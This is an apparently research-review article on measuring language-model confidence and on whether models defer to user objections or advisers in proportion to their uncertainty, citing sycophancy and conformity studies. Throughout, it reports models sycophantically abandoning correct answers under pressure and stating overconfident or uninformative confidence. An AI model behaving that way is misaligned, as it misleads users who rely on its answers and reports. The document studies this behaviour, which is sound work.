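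Good deference needs both properties. In the earlier two-option example, a model has a 0.6 chance of being right on half its questions and a 0.9 chance on the other half, and its adviser is right 80% of the time. Here are three versions of that model, each of which defers whenever its confidence is below 0.8:

| Version of the model | Confidence on hard half | Confidence on easy half | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy with adviser |
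|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, discriminating | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Calibrated only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Discriminating only | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Suppose two models each defer when their confidence is below an adviser's accuracy. The first is calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, and because that average is below the adviser's accuracy, it always defers. The second gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones but is poorly calibrated. Even its lowest confidence is above the adviser's accuracy, so it never defers.

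The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in an answer and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right a fraction $\mu$ of the time and always gives $\mu$ as its confidence scores $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but 0.09 at 90%. The *Brier skill score* corrects for this by using $\mu(1-\mu)$ as a baseline and measuring how far the model's score falls below it, as a fraction of the baseline.

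### Answer-token probability

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the logits $z_i$ of the option letters and convert them into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At a *temperature* $T$ of 1, these are the model's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 across the options. They show how strongly the model favours each letter when it answers, and computing them takes only one pass through the model.

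Training a model to hold conversations makes these probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU exam questions, tuning raised the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.04 to 0.24. The average increase was 0.13, and formatting the question as a chat added about 0.03. (They calculated ECE over all four options, not just the chosen one.)

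*Temperature scaling* is a common way to correct a model's confidence. Researchers choose the temperature $T$ that best fits the model's confidence to its accuracy on a separate set of questions with known answers. A $T$ above 1 reduces overconfidence. On a two-option question, for example, a lead of 4 in the logits gives the favoured answer a probability of 98% at $T=1$, 88% at $T=2$ and 73% at $T=4$.

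Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer a model rates most likely. On two-option questions, it also doesn't change how the model's answers rank by confidence across questions. If a model gives 98% to every answer and is right 70% of the time, scaling can lower every confidence to 70%. This brings its ECE to zero but leaves its AUROC at 0.5. A temperature fitted to one exam may also be wrong for a harder one.

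Scaling also changes whether an experiment tests if a model defers in line with its own confidence or in line with its actual accuracy. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 95% before scaling and 70% after, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time disagrees. If the model keeps its answer, it has followed its own confidence, but judged by its actual accuracy it should have deferred. The 70% is the experimenter's estimate of how often such answers are right, and the model may have no access to it.

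Token probabilities are hardest to interpret when the model reasons before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, this sentence biases the probability of the letter that follows. The probability of C may be close to 1 even if the model nearly reached a different conclusion.

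Other text before the answer can also change the answer's token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer and its stated confidence fixed in five open models and changed only the context in which they measured the token probability. This shifted the difference in expected calibration error between token probability and stated confidence by 0.287 on average, about as much as the difference itself (0.304). In 8 of 20 model-dataset combinations, it reversed which measure was better calibrated. Studies that compare these measures therefore need to report the exact prompt used for each.

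### Entropy over repeated samples

Asking the same question many times, in separate conversations, shows how much the answers vary. If option $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the answers, their *entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

measured in bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. A 90/10 split gives $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.47$ bits, an even split between two options gives 1 bit, and an even split over four gives 2 bits.

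If the model answers immediately with a letter, repeated sampling at the usual temperature of 1 only approximates the token probabilities. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons first, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning. It also works on commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. With free-form answers, researchers must first group the replies that mean the same thing, or differences in wording will look like uncertainty.

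A model's sampled answers can have zero entropy even when the model is uncertain. An option with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of never appearing in 100 samples. With only 10 samples, an option with a probability of 10% has a 35% chance of never appearing. At a temperature of zero, the model picks its most probable token every time, so the entropy will be near zero however unsure it is.

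A model can also make the same mistake consistently. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes resampling as a measure of self-confidence and warns that even an impressive model can be confidently wrong. If a model has learned a false date for a battle, it may give that date in all 100 samples. Drawing more samples would give a more precise estimate of its confidence but wouldn't reveal the error.

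Entropy also differs from the $p$ in the theory. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does a distribution with about 81% on one option and the rest spread evenly over three others. The model's confidence in its first choice is 50% in the first case and 81% in the second, and an adviser's accuracy of 70% falls between them. The share of samples that agree with the first answer is closer to $p$.

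Sampling also measures how much a model's answers vary, and that variation can be mistaken for deference. If a model draws a fresh answer each time, two draws differ 48% of the time when its answers split 60/40, but only 18% of the time when they split 90/10. So its switch rate would rise with entropy even if it ignored the user. Huang and Zhang's control without an objection is therefore especially important when an experiment uses entropy.

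### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, either as a percentage or by choosing from labels such as "very low" to "very high", which researchers convert to numbers. In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers ask the model whether an answer is correct and measure the probability it assigns to the token "true". Getting a percentage or label requires no access to the model's internals, and the rating can in principle cover an entire long answer. But the rating is generated text, and it may reflect how people usually express confidence more than how accurate the model is.

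Michael and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study, which means they fixed their analysis plan in advance. The study covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on difficult sets, such as logic problems from law school admission tests, and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

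To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that the prediction would fall within a given number of years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the true probability from life tables. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence therefore changed too little with difficulty, as one would expect of any noisy signal. On the hardest questions, an adviser who was right 20% of the time would have been twice as accurate as the models but, judging by the models' stated confidence, would have looked less accurate.

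For models marketed as reasoning models, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. They also gave more precise figures, with multiples of five making up 61% of their confidence reports, compared with 91% for the others. In small models, stated confidence may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did. An experiment that relied on such a model's stated confidence would have almost no unsure cases to compare with sure ones.

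*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, some unanswerable without inside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from early 2026, had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, so newer models are not always better calibrated. Comparable results for models released since then are hard to find.

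These Brier scores partly reflect accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but got 70.5% of the questions right while Gemini got 82.7%. If each had given their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual confidence ratings reduced this baseline error by about half, and Gemini's reduced it by only about 28%. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows that two answerers can have nearly equal Brier scores even when one is much better at recognizing its own errors.

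A model's stated confidence may also reflect the difficulty of the question more than the model's own ability. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each problem, with a yes or no answer. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance almost disappeared, so knowing that one model said yes and another said no gave almost no indication of which would do better.

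Knowing how hard a question is in general can still help a model decide when to consult a specialist. It is much less useful when the adviser is another language model, because a hard question lowers the accuracy of both models. Token probabilities may carry information beyond difficulty, at least in simple perceptual tasks. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they helped predict correctness even among stimuli of similar strength. The improvement was small. On one task, including token probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.970.

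### Confidence before and after the objection

In the theory, $p$ describes the model before it hears from the adviser. Confidence measured after an objection already reflects the weight the model gave the adviser. If a model switches from C to D after an objection, its probability for C will be low even if it was sure of C at the start. An experimenter who measured confidence at that point would find that low confidence in the original answer goes with switching in every model, including one that agrees with everybody.

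Researchers measure confidence in a first phase that doesn't mention the later decision about whether to defer, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). That study also collects the model's stated confidence in a separate pass, after the model has answered. This is a sensible precaution because asking for an answer and a confidence rating in the same prompt can change the answer.

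*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2025) measured how a user's suggestion affects confidence estimates. The researchers tested open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, on factual questions and on predicting how conversations would end. The user proposed an answer, sometimes adding "I am about 80% sure I am correct" or the same sentence with 20%. The researchers converted the model's token probabilities or stated confidence into a probability of being right, then compared Brier scores with and without the suggestion.

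The estimates mostly improved when users made suggestions. On the conversation task, Brier scores fell by 0.04 to 0.10 when every suggestion was wrong and by 0.12 to 0.13 when every suggestion was right. Part of the improvement may come from the change in accuracy alone. If wrong suggestions lower a model's accuracy from 60% to 20%, the Brier score for always giving the average accuracy as the estimate falls from 0.24 to 0.16, although the model has become worse at the task and no better at recognising its errors. Sicilia and colleagues also refitted the conversion for each level of user accuracy, so it could adjust to how often the suggestions were right, which is not possible in an ordinary conversation.

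The user's stated confidence also affected how reliable the estimates of the model's confidence were. When users said they were 20% sure and were right 20% of the time, their suggestions worsened the Brier scores of estimates based on token probability by 0.015 to 0.019. When users said they were 80% sure and were right 80% of the time, their suggestions improved the scores by about 0.01.

To correct for this, Sicilia and colleagues developed SyRoUP. It extends Platt scaling, which fits a slope $\alpha$ and an intercept $\beta$ to turn a raw confidence signal $Z$ into a probability $\hat{P}$:

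$$\log\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}} = \alpha Z + \beta + \gamma_1^{\top}u + Z\,\gamma_2^{\top}u.$$

The vector $u$ records whether the user made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. The terms containing $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ let the intercept and slope differ for each kind of user. On the conversation task with well-calibrated users, SyRoUP raised the Brier skill score of token probabilities from −0.6% to 5.0%. With badly calibrated users, the score was close to zero with either method. SyRoUP estimates whether the model's final answer is right after a suggestion, which helps someone decide whether to trust that answer, but it can't recover how sure the model was before the suggestion.

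A model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it, even before a user objects. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own. On MMLU, the average gap was 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with verbal labels. GPT-5.2 also showed gaps of 8 to 22 points.

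Calibration improved when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend this as a way to get more accurate confidence estimates. However, the two prompts also differed in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who gave the answer. The researchers also inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so it wasn't always one the model would have chosen. Under both presentations, the model's confidence in the four options added up to well over 100% on average.

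This bias works in the opposite direction from sycophancy, which would make models trust the user's answer more. In a pushback experiment, the first answer appears in the conversation as the model's own, so the inflated figure may be closer to the confidence that guides the model's decision. A study of whether deference follows confidence might reasonably use it. To judge whether the model ought to have deferred, a study needs the figure for the same answer in a user's message, which is closer to the model's accuracy.

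### Confidence in an answer and commitment to it

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether a model's stated confidence measures its probability of being right. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing what would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would show it to a fictitious user, or to abstain and reply "I don't know". Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the ratings predicted this choice and how well they predicted correctness.

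Stated confidence predicted whether the model would abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. Temperature-scaled token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. But such a gap can arise even if stated confidence is an honest estimate of accuracy. The calibrated, discriminating model in the earlier table has an AUROC of 0.70 for correctness, because some of its confident answers are wrong and some of its unsure ones are right. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.8, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly.

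Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of accuracy, the remainder should have predicted neither, so it seems to contain something like a readiness to stand by the answer.

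The argument depends on token probability capturing most of the model's evidence about whether its answer is right. This is plausible for the non-reasoning models, where token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. It is less plausible for the four reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better predictor in four of seven comparisons. Their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, and the probability of the final token captures only part of it.

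Kumaran studied abstention rather than pushback, but the same problem could affect tests of deference. If models that state high confidence keep their answers when a user objects, the rating and the behaviour may both reflect a readiness to stand by the answer that has little to do with whether it is right. Researchers can check for this by reporting how well the same ratings predict correctness and by repeating the analysis with token probabilities where available.

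A fourth way to measure a model's confidence is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is right, from the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). Kumaran trained two probes on the state of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of about 0.94, and the other predicted whether its answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.66. A probe can therefore pick up a strong signal that looks like confidence but mostly reflects what the model is about to do, so how well it measures $p$ depends on what it was trained to predict.

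## Do models give way more often when they are less sure?

A model that took its own uncertainty into account would change its answer more often on questions where it was unsure before the user spoke. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* with a two-stage method called MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation). They ran it on GPT-5.4 and six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered ten-option exam questions on medical diagnosis (921 questions), medical treatment (631), economics (844) and business (789).

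In the first stage, each open model answered every question 100 times at a temperature of 1. To limit costs, GPT-5.4 answered only 300 questions from each set, 50 times each. The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of a model's answers to a question, which is zero when they all agree.

The second stage cut each question to four options: the right answer and three wrong ones drawn at random. After the model chose, the user offered a fifth option, also wrong, and asked the model to decide between its original answer and the new one. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model switched, first at zero entropy and then at positive entropy.

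| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 37.1 → 50.5 | 32.2 → 43.1 | 13.5 → 40.9 | 22.8 → 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 → 53.2 | 26.2 → 32.0 | 11.8 → 29.1 | 14.1 → 17.4 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2 → 25.4 | 23.2 → 32.5 | 7.4 → 21.4 | 7.4 → 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.9 → 67.2 | 45.0 → 56.4 | 20.0 → 60.6 | 40.4 → 61.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 → 14.8 | 10.9 → 11.0 | 5.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 4.6 |
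| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 → 48.2 | 24.3 → 54.5 | 7.0 → 77.2 | 10.0 → 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 → 18.1 | 9.8 → 16.3 | 5.5 → 21.9 | 13.9 → 29.9 |
| Average | 29.0 → 39.6 | 24.5 → 35.1 | 10.1 → 37.6 | 16.2 → 29.9 |

Models switched answers more often when they were uncertain in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The average gap ranged from 10.6 percentage points on the two medical sets to 27.5 on economics, but it varied far more between individual models. Llama 3.3 switched on 7.0% of economics questions when its answers had all agreed and on 77.2% when they had not. GPT-5.4's rate barely changed on diagnosis, and Olmo 3.1 switched on fewer than 5% of business questions whether or not its answers had all agreed.

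Both extreme results come from few questions. Llama's overall switch rate on economics was 9.9%, which implies that it was unsure on only about 4% of the questions, or roughly 35. GPT-5.4 was unsure on roughly 100 of its 300 diagnosis questions. A rough 95% interval for its gap on those 300 questions runs from −8 to +11 points, so the true gap could be zero or close to the average.

Uncertainty also explains little of the total switching. If every model had switched at its zero-entropy rate on all questions, the average switching rates would have fallen by only two to three points (from 31.3% to 29.0% on diagnosis, for example). Even Llama made about two thirds of its economics switches on questions where its answers had never varied, because those questions were far more common.

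### More plausible options and more senior users

Guo and colleagues also varied how plausible the new option was, using either the wrong answer the model had picked most often from the original ten or the one it had picked least often. Plausible options generally raised switch rates, both at zero entropy and above it. At zero entropy, implausible options produced about the same switch rates as random ones, because models concentrate their answers on a few of the ten options and a random wrong one is usually implausible too.

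Suppose a model picks the same wrong option, F, in all 100 samples. The plausible version leaves F off the four-option list, so the model has to pick something else, and then the user offers F. If the model accepts, it has returned to its original answer, but the method records a switch. In the random version, this setup arises by chance on one in nine of the questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Some of the extra switching at zero entropy with plausible options may therefore have little to do with the user.

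The messages also varied by speaker. The neutral message only asked the model to consider an alternative. In the assertive message, the user said they believed the alternative was right, and a third message attributed it to the attending physician or to a panel of senior economists who had just reviewed the question. Models generally switched more often at each step.

On economics questions, authority raised the baseline switch rates of Mistral and Qwen, measured at zero entropy, but did not make them more sensitive to uncertainty. It did not change GPT-5.4's baseline, but made its switch rate rise faster with entropy. Olmo showed both effects. GPT-5.4's pattern is the closest to the interaction the theory predicts, in which a better adviser matters most when the model is unsure. But GPT-5.4 was unsure on only about 30 of its 300 economics questions, and a job title does not specify the panel's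 accuracy.

### What a switch at zero entropy means

Guo and colleagues use these results to distinguish two kinds of conformity. They call switching at zero entropy *pure sycophancy* and attribute it to alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to be a helpful assistant. They call switching at positive entropy *uncertainty-driven conformity* and attribute it to gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers argue that benchmarks overstate sycophancy when they pool the two.

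A model can give the same wrong answer every time, but the first label is based on the assumption that a model has no good reason to reconsider an answer it always gives. The study doesn't report how accurate the models were at zero entropy. It also doesn't score switches by whether the first answer was right, on the grounds that a model can't know this when it decides. Gemma 3 had zero entropy on about 90% of questions, so unless it was right on nearly all of those, many of its "certain" answers were consistent errors.

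This matters most when the suggestion comes from an expert. If 30% of a model's zero-entropy answers are wrong and a panel of economists is right 90% of the time, the model would often do well to follow the panel, but MUSE would count this as pure sycophancy. That label could fairly be applied to a model that trusts its own confidence, because it would be deferring against that confidence with no sign that it is unreliable on that particular question. But a model with some general knowledge of how often it is confidently wrong would have a reason to defer anyway.

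The main experiment has the opposite problem. Its neutral message doesn't say that the new option is right, so a sycophantic model has no user opinion to agree with. If the model switches, it may be because it treats the offered option as a hint or because it was told to re-evaluate.

There is better evidence that models abandon correct answers in which they have high confidence. Lee considered only correct first answers and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8% after a user asked "Are you sure?" without giving a reason. Confidence still helped predict which correct answers Qwen3-4B would abandon, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for short replies and 0.80 for long ones.

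The second label overstates the role of uncertainty. Qwen 2.5 32B switched its answer on 48.9% of diagnosis questions when entropy was zero, meaning its answers were consistent, and on 67.2% when entropy was above zero. Whatever caused the switching at zero entropy presumably still applied when its answers varied, so uncertainty explains at most the 18.3-point difference.

Guo and colleagues tested only models that had been through alignment training, which they list as a limitation. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 training checkpoints. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as the model's own, then compared the effect of an opposing opinion with that of a neutral remark. Most of the models already yielded before post-training (the stages after general text prediction, which include alignment). Between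 the base model and the released one, the probability of switching changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 when instruction-style data entered the later part of pretraining.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about bare objections. The base models they tested mostly kept their answers when a user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and every post-trained version gave up right answers more often than its base. The studies differ in what the model had to defend, since Yao and colleagues counted only right answers that the model had produced, while Huang and Cai planted both verdicts on every scenario. Either way, zero entropy doesn't show which stage of training a switch comes from.

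### Why a sycophantic model would also show a gradient

Guo and colleagues reason that if sycophancy alone caused conformity, switching would not depend on uncertainty. But an answer changes only when the user's influence outweighs the model's initial preference, and a weak preference takes less to outweigh. Yao and colleagues make this precise. Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the option the user names, and let $p_0$ and $p$ be the model's probabilities before and after the user's claim. The model's *lead* and the user's *push* are

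$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{p_0(\hat{a})}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead} - \log\frac{p(\hat{a})}{p(x)}.$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. On a two-option question, a lead of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence and a lead of 4 to 98%. A push of 3 lowers confidence in the first answer to 27% and in the second to 73%, so the model changes the first answer and keeps the second, although the push was the same. A constant push can also produce a sudden drop in switching as confidence rises, like the drops that *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* reports.

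Yao and colleagues found roughly this pattern in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when the user's claim came before the question. Between the answers a model was least sure of and those it was most sure of, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three while the lead grew several-fold, so the switch rate fell steeply.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) applied the same decomposition to 56 open models and 13 kinds of pressure. Instruction tuning cut the switch rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same items, mainly by increasing the models' lead. Relative to the spread of each model's leads, the tuned models were no harder to push. De Marez and colleagues note that training a model to be less overconfident could therefore make it more sycophantic, and that neither accuracy nor calibration scores would show this.

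A constant push doesn't prove that a model is sycophantic either, because an agent that weighed the evidence perfectly would also show one. The size of that agent's push would depend on the adviser's accuracy. On a two-option question, a push of 3 is correct for an adviser who is right about 95% of the time and far too large for one who is guessing. The gradient looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the model gave the adviser the right weight.

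### When confidence stops protecting an answer

The clearest evidence against the idea that models give way more often when they are less sure comes from the conversational part of the same study. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option. OLMo-2 changed its answer in every case among the fifth of its answers that it held most firmly, and the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did so in nearly every case. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because the models responded the same way whether they held an answer firmly or loosely. When the user objected without naming an alternative, the same models gave up firmly held answers less often than loosely held ones.

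MUSE also names an alternative in the second turn, yet most of its models gave way more often when they were less sure. It tested larger models, used a main message that contained no assertion, and included cases where the first answer was wrong. Any of these could explain the difference.

The way researchers measure confidence may also matter. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception among Yao and colleagues' instruction-tuned models. Its switch rate fell from near the maximum on its least confident answers to about a quarter on its most confident. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found the reverse in a Qwen model of the same generation and size during several turns of persuasion. The answers that Qwen kept throughout had begun with lower confidence (2.85 on average) than those it gave up (3.59 to 4.01). GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, as expected, kept the answers in which they had started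 out more confident.

### Current frontier models

The remaining explanation for a gradient is that answers are unstable, because even a model that ignores the user would then switch answers more often when its entropy is higher. MUSE can't rule this out because it has no control condition that omits the suggestion.

Huang and Zhang do have such a control, and the gradient remains when it is applied. They drew 21 answers to each moral scenario. Across ten recent models, a user who was fairly confident of the opposite verdict had an effect about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's own answers were split than on those where all 21 agreed. When the user said only that the answer didn't seem right, the difference was about 37 points.

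The confident user moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 92 points on the ten scenarios where it was least settled and by 17.5 points on those where its answers had all agreed. But there were so many settled scenarios that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most, much as in the MUSE data.

The most resistant models changed so few answers that there is almost no deference to explain. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers at any level of uncertainty when the user stated an opinion. GPT-6 Astra, which ran with its earlier reasoning attached, changed 2 of 24,000 answers. The question for such models is whether they would still defer to an adviser who deserved it.

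In a further check, Huang and Zhang replaced the model's usual verdict with one it had given in only a minority of its samples. Nine of the ten models abandoned these minority verdicts more often under the confident opinion than in the control, by 33 to 77 points. Huang and Zhang attribute most of this to the models returning to their usual view, not to deference. The same effect could occur in any study that challenges a single sampled answer, because on uncertain questions that answer is sometimes one the model rarely gives.

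*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times. It then chose between candidate words, first alone and again after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen its less preferred word.

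With ten participants, the share choosing the group's word rose by 49 points when that word was an alternative the model often wrote unprompted. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never written but which was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for one with a distant meaning. For the models' own alternatives, the rise ranged from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A unanimous group could therefore shift these models between answers they already found plausible, but not to an implausible one. The sentences have no single correct word, so the experiment can't show whether the models were wrong to follow the group.

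### Whether giving way improves the answer

Every suggestion in MUSE is wrong, so switching can never raise accuracy. If the first answer was wrong too, the model must choose between two wrong options. A model performs best by refusing every suggestion, and the design can't distinguish an unsure model that defers sensibly from one that accepts any suggestion.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models with both helpful and harmful nudges. On factual questions, the models followed helpful nudges about 1.6 times as readily as harmful ones, and more capable models were more selective. On moral questions, the ratio was 1.04 and capability made no difference. Testing only harmful nudges would have shown compliance in both domains but not this contrast.

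Huang and Zhang also checked whether models switched toward or away from the right answer on arithmetic problems. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. It did so largely by recalculating. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% without pressure to at least 70% under most of the civil messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without visible working. An objection can therefore prompt a model to check its answer or simply to give it up, and either response could make it give way more often when it is less sure.

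### The comparison with human conformity

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished *normative influence*, where people conform to be accepted or to avoid conflict, from *informational influence*, where people conform because they are unsure and assume that others know better. Guo and colleagues suggest that pure sycophancy in models corresponds to normative influence, and uncertainty-driven conformity to informational influence.

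But normative influence depends on a wish for acceptance and is stronger when others are watching, as *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) explains. Certainty doesn't define it, because an unsure person can conform to fit in, and a confident one can yield to someone who plainly knows more. A test for normative influence would vary whether the group sees the answer or what the model stands to lose by dissenting, and MUSE varied neither.

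One experiment found signs of normative influence where uncertainty was greatest. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave models private evidence and public information that balanced exactly, so a rational agent would have no preference. On the legal task, the most uncertain of the three, the models sided with the public information more often than with their private evidence. They favoured their private evidence on the medical and investment tasks. The result is preliminary because the tasks differ in subject as well as uncertainty, but it gives a reason not to treat uncertainty as a marker of informational influence.

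Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label their conditions with the same two terms but deny that a model feels social pressure, which is a safer way to use them. Informational influence in people involves both being unsure and believing that the other party knows more. MUSE measured uncertainty with some care, but varied how much the speaker seemed to know only through the speaker's job title.

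## Do models weigh their confidence against what the adviser knows?

An adviser's stated accuracy gives a model a figure to compare with its own confidence, which MUSE's job titles do not. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London told a model that another language model had answered the same question, and how often that adviser was right. The figures below come from the July 2025 preprint of the study, which was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

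Each question named a city and offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was about 50% above or below the right one. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, got roughly three quarters of the questions right. In the second turn, the adviser's answer agreed with the model's, disagreed with it or was replaced with "xx". The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, with an explanation that 50% was chance and that 70% accuracy meant a 70% chance that this answer was correct. The researchers invented the adviser, including its answers and accuracy.

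The researchers also either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". A language model works only from the text it is given, so replacing the answer removes any memory of it, which can't be done with a person. The combinations of conditions gave 36 versions of the second turn, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter in the first turn, before any advice, corrected by temperature scaling.

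### The switching threshold

Suppose the model has confidence $p$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $q$ picks the other option. Either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability $p(1-q)$ if their errors are independent, or the reverse, which has probability $(1-p)q$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first answer is right is now

$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}.$$

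This falls below one half exactly when $q > p$, which is the rule for deferring derived earlier. The ideal switching threshold therefore equals the adviser's accuracy.

If a model has a confidence of 0.8 in its first answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the two products are $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ and $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$. The probability that the first answer is right falls to $0.24/0.38$, or 0.63, so the model should stand by it but be much less sure. If the same adviser had agreed, the probability would have risen to $0.56/0.62$, or 0.90. An ideal agent therefore loses 17 points of confidence from disagreement and gains 10 from agreement, so reacting more strongly to disagreement than to agreement isn't in itself an error.

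Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma 3 12B's actual threshold as the confidence at which it switched half the time, with the first answer hidden and 10,000 questions per condition. They estimated thresholds only for advisers up to 70% accurate, because the model switched almost every time when the adviser was better than that. The last column applies the formula above to an answer exactly at Gemma's threshold.

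| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal threshold | Gemma's threshold | Chance that an answer at Gemma's threshold is still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 88% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 91% |

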